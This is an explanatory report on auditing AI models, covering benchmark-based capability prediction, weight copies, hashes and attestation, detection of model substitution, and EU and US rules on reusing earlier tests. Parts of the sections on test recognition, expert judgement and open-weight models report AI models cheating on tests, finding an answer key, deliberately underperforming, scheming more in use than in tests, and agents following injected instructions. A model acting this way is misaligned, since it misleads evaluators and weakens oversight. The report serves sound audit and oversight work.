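The researchers used old results to imitate a saturated benchmark. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the next. A task counted as saturated if the three best earlier models had all solved it. The judges were AI models. They saw only successful transcripts from the saturated tasks and had to predict how well each newer model would do on the harder ones, where the researchers had already measured its performance. The 16 newer models were from late 2025 and early 2026, and the tasks covered science,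 mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

The best method was to show the judge two transcripts at a time and ask which showed more ability. Comparing the new model with earlier ones of known ability placed it on the same scale. The mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. The typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, was about 0.5 units of ability, a little less than half the baseline's 1.2.

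Results were best in coding, where the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. In science and mathematics the improvement was not statistically significant. The judge also needed the model's reasoning, at least in some fields. Without it, the error in cybersecurity rose from 0.20 to 0.75. This is a problem for outside auditors, because developers often withhold the reasoning of their best models. In coding, however, the method beat the baseline on all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with all reasoning hidden.

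The method failed when reasoning models arrived in early 2025. The researchers repeated the test in mathematics for that period, using only earlier models for comparison. The squared error was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge underestimated all five reasoning models, by 2.1 to 3.0 units.

In the simplest statistical model of this kind, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 2.7. An underestimate of 2.1 units then means that the true odds are about eight times the predicted odds. If the judge's prediction implied a 20% chance of solving a task, the true chance would be about 67%, or about 83% if the underestimate were 3.0 units. In both cases, an auditor who considered a model safe if its chance was below 50% would have judged it safe when its true chance was well above that threshold.

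The judge may have erred partly because it misread the long reasoning, but its error was still 3.37 when the reasoning was hidden. The relationship between how a model solves easy tasks and what else it can do had changed. In the main test, the judge did about as well on models far ahead of the earlier ones as on those close to them, so a larger gap in ability didn't by itself cause such failures. Auditors should therefore be most careful when a developer has changed its training method, even if the new model doesn't seem much better on familiar tasks.

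### When to use judgement with tests and when to use it alone

Tests can mislead too, and noticing this often takes judgement, as it did when METR's staff found cheating in GPT-5.4's successful runs. Interpreting a score also takes judgement. Because researchers disagree about what test results mean, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate given various hypothetical results.

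*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on a virology test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Active Site found no significant benefit to novices in the laboratory from the models available in mid-2025, though an auditor might have inferred a large one from the test scores. Answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out, and a benchmark score can't show how much that difference matters. Most forecasters also misjudged the benefit, so a trial was needed to measure it.

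Experts can also use evidence that comes too late or is too unusual for a benchmark. For example, an expert who knows the developer's plans can allow for training that a checkpoint hasn't yet had. In the earlier invented example, the five past gains were 2, 5, 9, 14 and 18 points, and the margin was 18. Suppose an expert had seen each training plan in advance and predicted gains of 4, 6, 8, 11 and 14 points. The most any prediction fell short of the actual gain was 4 points. If the expert predicts a gain of 10 for the next model, the auditor can add those 4 points and use a margin of 14 instead of 18.

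The chance of exceeding that margin is still one in six, provided that the six forecasting errors are exchangeable. The longer test in the same example put the checkpoint's upper limit at about 26%. Adding the margin of 14 points gives the deployed model a limit of about 40%, below the 50% threshold. If the expert instead expects intensive laboratory training to add 20 points, the margin becomes 24 and the limit about 50%, so the inability claim fails. The fixed margin of 18 would have given a limit of about 44%, and the claim would have passed. The auditor can calculate the 4-point correction for the expert's errors only because someone tested the five earlier final models.

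Expert judgement also depends on testing when the experts start from test scores. Murray and colleagues warn that if testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, the risk estimates will all be too low. Adding more experts wouldn't fix this, because they would start from the same faulty score.

Some questions have to be answered by judgement because no test of a model can answer them. For example, the number of criminal groups that would attempt an attack depends on people. Judgement can also be enough for a decision to add protection, because a mistake there does less harm.

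Relying on expert judgement alone for an inability claim is reasonable only if the model would remain below the threshold even after allowing generously for the errors experts have made on similar questions. This might be true of a small model that has performed poorly in every relevant skill. It is much harder to argue for a new frontier model, because most experts in the virology survey were wrong by more than five years. If the experts' plausible range comes near the threshold, or the developer has changed how it trains its models, the auditor needs to test the deployed model.

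## Copying the weights and proving which model was tested

Auditors can test a deployed model more directly than inspectors can test most products. A helmet factory crushes a few helmets to measure their strength, then infers the strength of the ones it sells. A model's weights are a file, and a copy matches the original exactly. If the tested and deployed models have the same weights and run under the same conditions, the gap G between them is zero and the auditor needs no margin.

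A copy also stays as it was when the auditor received it, even if the developer changes the original. The auditor can run it on many machines at once, so 40 attempts at a ten-hour task take ten hours instead of more than two weeks. The auditor can also run destructive tests, such as training the copy on hazardous material or deleting parts of it to see which skills disappear, and then start again from the untouched file.

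### What a copy costs

Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and the developer stores each in two bytes. The file's size is

1.05 trillion × 2 bytes = 2.1 terabytes

A connection that carries 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second would transfer it in 28 minutes. One large hard disk could hold several such files.

Running the copy takes much more equipment. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 15 of them. Long tasks and parallel attempts need more memory.

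Keeping the copy secure may be harder still. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that a developer may restrict access to the weights even among its own staff. Someone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so the auditor needs security about as good as the developer's, which a small non-profit may not be able to afford.

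### Open-weight models

These difficulties mostly disappear when a developer publishes its weights, because the weights are no longer secret. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than using the vendors' services. That can only be true of the open models, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4.

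According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. The difference in safeguards was much larger. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.

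The 94% is for R1-0528's weights without any filters that DeepSeek may put around its own service. The 8% may partly reflect filters around the closed American models, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the weights.

CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that CAISI ran the weights on rented H200 and B200 chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To rule out set-up errors, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the public GPQA-Diamond science questions. This was a sensible check, but a matching score on short questions is weaker evidence that the set-up suited long tasks with tools.

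CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them were kept private. DeepSeek's own figures had shown V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. An auditor who had the exact weights but relied on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks would have overestimated the model.

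Outsiders with enough chips can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, which matters because the US government has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones. As with gpt-oss, they can also get around the safeguards, and NIST (2026) warned about this in its July evaluation of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model.

### Three ways to reach a closed model's weights

With a closed model, both the developer and the auditor have secrets to protect. The auditor wants to keep its questions private because a developer that sees them could train on them, and because some contain information with national-security value. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. They say OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" ARC-AGI test, not the fully held-out one, because questions sent to a developer's servers may not stay secret.

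A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a technical solution to this problem. It is an isolated part of a processor with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The table compares it with giving the auditor a copy of the weights and with letting the auditor work at the developer's offices.

| | Copy held by the auditor | Access at the developer's offices | Secure enclave |
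|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk to the weights | Theft from the auditor | Misuse by visitors with deep access | A flaw in the hardware or software |
| Who can see the test questions | The auditor | The developer too, if it logs the tests | The auditor, unless the enclave fails |
| Freedom to alter the model | Full | Whatever the developer permits | Whatever both sides agreed beforehand |
| Evidence of which weights ran | The auditor can check the file | Often the developer's word | A signed record from the hardware |

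*Attestable Audits* (2025) reports an enclave prototype that ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the test code and data, and the enclave publishes a signed result in a public registry. This works well for a fixed benchmark but is less suitable for an investigator who wants to follow up a strange answer with something new, because each code change needs fresh approval.

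Working at the developer's offices is better for that kind of investigation because the auditor can also ask staff what they know. An auditor needs either its own copy of the model or broad permissions on the developer's machines to run tests that retrain the model. The auditor's copy could also stay in the developer's building, on machines that only the auditor controls. This would protect the weights from theft at another site and prevent the developer from logging the auditor's questions, but the auditor would still have to trust the developer not to interfere with the hardware.

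In any of these arrangements except a verified enclave, the developer could supply one version for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it has a motive to do so, because the version customers like best may not be the one that does best in a safety test.

### Hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters. Changing one bit of a 2.1-terabyte file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash. The developer can publish a model's hash without revealing anything useful about its weights.

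Before testing the file, the auditor calculates its hash and records it in the audit report. Anyone with access to the deployed file can later calculate its hash too, and if the two hashes match, the files are the same. A hash identifies a model more reliably than an arbitrary version number, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as one way to identify models, because a developer could give two sets of weights the same number, by mistake or on purpose.

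But matching hashes don't prove that the company's service uses either file. Different hashes also don't measure how much two models differ, because converting the weights to another file format changes the hash without changing the model's behaviour, while two weeks of post-training may change both.

### Attestation

Attestation links a running service to a hash of the model's weights. When an enclave starts, the hardware measures the software inside it and signs the measurement with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. That software hashes the weights before it loads them. A user can then check the signature and compare the weights' hash with the one in the audit report.

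If everything works, weights that differ by even one bit fail the check, so there is no statistical error to estimate. The guarantee depends on the manufacturer keeping its keys safe and on the chip having no exploitable flaw. Someone also has to inspect the software, because a program could report the expected hash while loading different weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the software would need to be open source and that users would need a reliable source for the hashes.

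Cai and colleagues also measured how much an enclave slows a model down. They ran a small Llama model on one chip with 64 requests at a time. Total output fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. The slowdown may be different for a frontier model spread over many chips. Cai and colleagues think the main obstacle is whether providers will be willing to adopt the technology.

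A company that serves a model from thousands of machines would have to attest all of them. Otherwise its router could send some requests to attested machines and the rest to machines running other weights.

A provider that can't offer enclaves may still let an auditor rerun some of its requests on a trusted copy and compare the results. *DiFR* (2025) tested this on three open models. When the auditor's hardware and software closely matched the provider's, the method reliably detected large and small configuration errors. When the researchers allowed for a wide range of legitimate hardware and software, the method still caught weights compressed to four bits, but it sometimes missed small changes, such as a slightly wrong setting for how randomly the model chooses words.

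### Comparing a service's answers with a reference

Most customers have neither a hash nor an enclave, and can only compare a service's answers with those of a reference copy. Checking for identical wording doesn't work even when the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two open models, with each set to choose the most probable word every time, and the answers never matched exactly. Different chips and programs round numbers differently, which can change one word and then everything after it.

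Testers therefore compare the overall pattern of many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used an average of ten answers per prompt to test whether a service and the reference produced the same distribution of text. The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% across a range of alterations. The paper applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Those providers may have compressed the model to save money or used unusual serving software, so they weren't necessarily dishonest.

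Cai and colleagues found several ways to defeat such tests. A classifier that could tell different models apart about 98% of the time did no better than guessing at telling a model from its compressed version. When a provider replaced a fifth of a large model's answers with those of a compressed version, Gao and colleagues' test detected this about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

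Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, have since developed a test for services that replace only some answers. It needs the weights of the claimed model, which give the probability of every token in an answer. The less probable a token, the higher its "surprisal". Each answer gets a score:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An answer with a total surprisal of 58 scores 3.6 if the claimed model would average 40 with a standard deviation of 5. If an honest provider makes the model's word choice more random, the scores of all its answers rise together. The method therefore first finds the level of randomness at which the batch's scores centre on about zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest service would usually produce.

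Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services they had classed as honest, and the highest false alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. They also simulated dishonest services by mixing in answers from other models. The table shows how often the test caught a service that claimed to offer Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but used another model for 10% of 200 requests.

| Model actually used for 10% of answers | Short answers | Longer answers, default settings |
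|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

About 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute. For short answers, more than the threshold of seven had to stand out, and answers from a closely related model often don't. The older release from the developer's platform was the hardest to detect. With longer answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. The test did much better on the same release from another provider, so the service's settings must matter as well as the weights.

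Under the same calibration, adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', caught none of the main substitutes in short answers. *API-TAIL* therefore improves on them, and each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees to the service. But it is weakest at detecting closely related models, which are the substitutes auditors worry about most. Two checkpoints from the last weeks of training could be even more alike than two releases. Services that compressed the weights to four bits also passed the test on short answers.

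An auditor with a copy of a closed model's weights could use this method, but the public can't. The auditor would send ordinary-looking requests to the public service and score the answers with its copy. The test would flag some services for innocent reasons. In 79% of short-answer audits, it flagged a service that openly adds its own standing prompt, and it might also flag Fable 5.2 for passing blocked cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8.

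### What access to a model's internals adds

An auditor who has the weights can also examine the activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer on the way to an answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much this helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it had, and how much of the target model it could see.

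They tested the probe on three tasks. For fairness, it estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. For manipulation, it had to detect when a developer had reported the model's response to a different input. For lies, it had to detect when a language model had given an answer it could have identified as false. The scores for manipulation and lies are the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest response above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

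| Task | Effect of seeing more of the model | Effect of more queries or a larger probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, in small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by up to 0.10 from either |
| Manipulation, in small classifiers | Average score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Little gain beyond about 100 queries, and little from larger probes |
| Lies, in four language models | The layer nearest the output added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | More transcripts added 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

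A probe with access to only a classifier's final yes-or-no answers couldn't detect manipulation, however many queries it made. Extra access helped little in testing fairness, which depends only on the outputs. For detecting lies, 100 transcripts with one internal layer gave a better score (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without internal layers (0.90), and 3,000 with one layer gave 0.98.

Goyal and colleagues trained the probes for lies on cases where the model had been instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data, and more access sometimes lowered the score. An auditor looking for deception in a new model doesn't know in advance what form it will take, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure.

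The study also didn't cover access to the weights themselves. Its probes could read activations, but they couldn't be used to retrain the model, and retraining is often the main reason for wanting a copy. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which one team had the weights and training data of a model with a hidden objective and another team could only query it. Only the team with the weights and training data found the objective.

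### What the same weights leave open

Identical weights don't guarantee identical safeguards or harnesses. The developer may also update the model the day after the auditor copies it. Including a hash of the tested weights in the report makes that change detectable, but the auditor would have to test the new weights to know what the change did.

Providers can also run the original weights at a lower numerical precision. Cai and colleagues compared several open models with versions compressed to eight bits per number. Most scores barely changed, but Llama 3 8B's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. As with a compressed checkpoint, testing the full-precision file errs on the side of caution about what the deployed model can do, but not about how it behaves.

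### Models that recognise tests

A model may also act differently because it has picked up signs that it is in a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. Rearranged, this gives

rate in use = rate in tests − evaluation differential

In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence suggests that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use (a differential of −20 points), the rate in use is 25%. The claim is then false, even though the model that passed the test had exactly the weights that users have.

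More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't show this difference. Over an even mix of tests and ordinary use, a model that always misbehaves in ordinary use and never in tests has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

Anthropic's models often show signs of recognising that they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on reading activations, which found signs that a model had recognised an evaluation in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to take part. In about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said that it might be in a test. An auditor who reads only a model's output will therefore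 probably miss many cases of recognition.

Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. In one test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. In capability tests, the more serious worry is that a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly, because testers could then wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. A finding that a model can do something still holds if the model recognised the test, as long as it didn't cheat, but a finding that it rarely does something harmful is much less reliable.

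Auditors can make tests more realistic, but so far not realistic enough to pass for real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied audits in which one AI model invents a situation and plays everyone in it except the model under test. They showed the tested model one transcript from such an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time, Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%.

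Ahlqvist and colleagues then had the tested model criticise each step of the audit before it happened, so that the simulator could rewrite whatever looked artificial. The rates rose to 26%, 7% and 6%. In coding tasks, running the model inside a real coding tool such as Claude Code also helped, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone. These figures probably exaggerate how often models recognise tests, because a model that can pick out the audit when asked to compare two transcripts won't necessarily notice it in the middle of a task. In more realistic audits, Sonnet 4.6 was more willing to go along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. It had tended to refuse them when the audit made the harm obvious.

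With a copy of the weights, an auditor can look in the activations for signs that the model recognises a test, or suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that a model took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test. The auditor could also train the copy on the task itself, which may draw out a skill the model was hiding.

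### Keeping a copy for incidents

Investigators may need these methods most after something has gone wrong, when the developer is likely to be retraining the model or taking it out of service. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside researchers in the Hugging Face investigation could not query the main model involved. The researchers therefore couldn't rerun the incident with it.

To make that possible, a developer would have to keep the weights of every model it deploys, including those only its staff use, long enough for investigators to learn of an incident and arrange access. It would also have to keep the harness, the standing prompts, the filters and the numerical settings, because without them a model may not repeat what it did. Storing a 2.1-terabyte file costs little. Having enough chips available to run an old model costs more, and the machines would have to be cut off from the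 internet if the incident was an attack.

The developer should also agree in advance who may run the copy, since it will have more reason to refuse once it is under investigation. If the developer gave the hash to an outsider before any incident, investigators can check that the file they receive is the one registered and not a later, retrained version. They would need an attestation record from the time of the incident to show that this file was the one running then.

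## Rules on when earlier tests may be reused

Auditors rarely get a closed model's weights, so someone has to decide when tests of an earlier model are sufficient. In the European Union, developers can make that decision under conditions set out in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

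Signing the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to this chapter only. It does not list Meta or DeepSeek.

### What counts as "similarly safe or safer"

Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must assess the model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities. It must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The signatory has fewer duties for a given risk if it judges the model "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

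The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. In the second case, the EU's AI Office must also have received a report on the model. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes it does if the company built the model or has everything it would need to assess the model fully itself, including the weights. A company that knew less about a rival's closed model would have to show that it knew enough, and allow a safety margin for what it didn't know. In every case, the company must have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

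The cut-off date allows companies to use reference models that nobody assessed under the Code. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters gave o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. A company could use its own model from that period as the reference for a small new model, but could hardly use it for a new flagship, which would outscore it.

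To qualify, the new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to occur, as far as the company can reasonably foresee. It must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, although the company may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

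The benchmark condition amounts to a claim that the gap G is zero or negative. Companies must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but the Code doesn't specify how wide. Suppose the old and new models each solve 61 of 100 questions, with a separate random set for each model. The 95% interval for the difference between their true success rates would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the interval, but a light-weight benchmark may still be too small to detect a gap that matters.

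| Duty | What changes if the model qualifies |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months, for a company's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the report | Not required |

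The company must still evaluate the model itself and justify the comparison to the AI Office. But if it wrongly judges the model to be similar, it skips the outside test most likely to expose the mistake. Companies could reduce this problem by commissioning outside tests for a random sample of the models they consider similar, much as Schultzberg suggests for product changes.

Small increases could add up if each new model served as the reference for the next. The Code seems to prevent this, because a reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped parts of it presumably wouldn't qualify. But the Code doesn't explicitly rule out such chains, and a company might argue that an assessment with permitted exemptions is still complete.

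If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers it has a dangerous skill, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. That is a long time in an industry where Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026.

The Code uses a simpler comparison for security. It does not require a company to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The dangerous mistake here is to overestimate the downloadable model, and the choice of benchmarks can cause this. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks could have done so for V4 Pro.

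### A successor with the same scores and new tools

Suppose a company fully assessed a model whose only tool was web search. Customers can also connect its successor to a computer on which it can work for days, and to a laboratory where robots carry out experiments. The successor gets the same scores on the old biology questions and hacking exercises, but the company ran those tests without either new tool.

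For biological weapons, the successor should fail the condition about new routes to harm. The old risk scenario might have involved a novice following the model's instructions at a laboratory bench. In Active Site's trial, novices with AI models did no better at such work than novices with only the internet. A model that can send instructions straight to a robot may remove the need for manual laboratory skills, and the old questions would not have measured this.

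The new computer may not create a new scenario for cyberattacks, since the company might already have assumed that attackers would supply one. But the Code requires evaluations to match how the company expects people to use the model, including its tools, so equal scores without the computer are not enough. Suppose the reference model solved 48% of the hacking exercises with the tools it had, and the successor solves 48% without the new computer and 60% with it. The successor is then no longer "similarly safe" unless the company can show that the 12-point difference does not materially affect the risk.

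The wording of the last condition differs between copies of the Code. The PDF by Samwald and colleagues includes architecture and "affordances" (what a model has access to) among the differences a company must consider, while the Future of Life Institute copy lists only capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The result for this successor should be the same under either wording, because both also exclude a model if there are other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased. Elsewhere, the Code treats access to tools as a possible source of systemic risk.

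Keeping the old weights and adding only the tools would not avoid the problem. Under the Code, comparisons between models are between single versions, and a model with different tools counts as a different version. The Code also lists additional tools as an example of a change that can require a company to update its report. Before offering a deliberate change of this kind on the market, the company must finish a new full assessment.

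So the definition handles this example well if the company applies it carefully. A company that wanted to avoid outside testing could still decide that an increase was not "material", or not look for differences that it would have to consider if it found them. The AI Office would have to spot this from the company's justification.

### Giving "appropriate" access a meaning

When the Code requires outside evaluation, evaluators must get adequate access, information and time. They should have a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, "as appropriate", internal data such as activations. Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean common best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each of these standards.

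| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Asking questions and reading answers, possibly with filters off | Basic facts, such as the standing prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, state of the art | Also word probabilities, some activations, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | More detail, such as test methods and how well the safeguards perform | A significant jump in capability |
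| AL3, more innovative | Full access to activations and gradients, with custom training methods | Full internal test reports and details of the training data | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

The levels would help evaluators explain what they could and couldn't do, and would make it easier to see when a company had given less access than the situation required.

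Choosing an access level can require the same judgement that the evaluation is meant to check. If a company gives an evaluator AL1 access because it considers an update minor, the evaluator has fewer ways to discover otherwise. It would be safer to start with the access level that suited the previous full assessment and reduce it only after some tests on the new weights.

However much access evaluators have to a substitute, they still have to infer how the deployed model will behave. Charnock and colleagues include training checkpoints among the things an evaluator might receive, and this inference is needed even with full access to a checkpoint's activations. Information about the remaining training, such as how much of it covers hazardous subjects, may limit G more than deeper access to the checkpoint would.

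The Code treats 20 business days as long enough for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in that time that the tested version is too different from the released one. A longer test can therefore make the tested version a worse substitute. A company could avoid this problem by giving evaluators a checkpoint for most of the time and the final weights for a few days, so they could repeat the tests most likely to show a change.

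After release, the company must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to that version's least restricted counterpart, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company may not train on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are better for evaluators than those in METR's assessments, where companies kept redaction rights, but they don't give outsiders access to models that only staff use. The Code's main deadline for a full assessment is also the day a model goes on the market, and an internal model may never be put on the market.

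### When companies test again

Developers' frameworks first tied new tests to effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. A developer that doubles its computation and finds a method that needs half as much has increased its effective compute fourfold. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold figure but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated improvements. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

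An outsider with access to training records could check whether a company had followed such a rule, but it is harder to know what the rule achieved. On the invented loss curve used earlier, with b = 0.1, a fourfold increase in computation removes about 13% of the loss that more computation can remove, and a sixfold increase removes about 16%. Neither figure shows whether a dangerous skill has appeared. Effective compute also became harder to measure meaningfully as developers made more of their progress after pretraining.

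Later frameworks rely more on judgement about what has changed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers any significant change in deployment that makes the existing report no longer reasonably applicable. Minor updates and smaller models trained from larger ones are covered if their capabilities have increased unexpectedly. OpenAI can't know whether an update meets that condition without running at least some tests on it.

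Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a risk assessment for the first release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. In February 2026 Anthropic rebuilt its policy around regular Risk Reports, though it still makes some decisions model by model, as it did for Mythos 5.2.

The newer triggers can catch changes that a multiple of compute would miss, such as a new tool or better post-training. But two people at the same company could reasonably disagree about whether an improvement is "material", and an outsider has little basis for objecting. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same difficulty in 12 companies' frameworks, where many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" that made it hard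 to tell whether a company had kept them. They scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores measure only the written frameworks, so a company may have tested more often than its framework required.

A combined rule would be better than either kind alone. The company would run quick tests on every new set of weights and every major new tool, and repeat the full assessment after a fixed period or a fixed rise in scores, whichever came first. It could still choose to test sooner, but it couldn't put off a test by calling a change immaterial.

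Similarity to an earlier model can also justify more protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each added protections because Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached a level of serious biological risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, has a company presume that any model with scores similar to theirs on biology benchmarks has reached that level too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise. If that presumption is wrong, the only result is unnecessary safeguards, whereas wrongly claiming that a model is as safe as an earlier one could leave a dangerous model without outside testing.

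### What American state laws leave to the developer

California's SB 53 gives legal force to some of these company documents. As Stelling and colleagues explain, it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it's unclear what would count as one.

The law also requires a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify whether the tests behind them must use the deployed weights. A developer could therefore report results from an earlier checkpoint without breaking that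 provision, as long as it didn't mislead anyone about what it had tested.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so it probably leaves the same choice to developers.

For an auditor, the most useful part of California's law may be its link to the company's framework. If a company promises in its framework to test the final weights of every release, a regulator might be able to enforce that promise. A promise to test "as appropriate" would be much harder to enforce. But the possibility of fines also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

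### What a report has to disclose about the tested model

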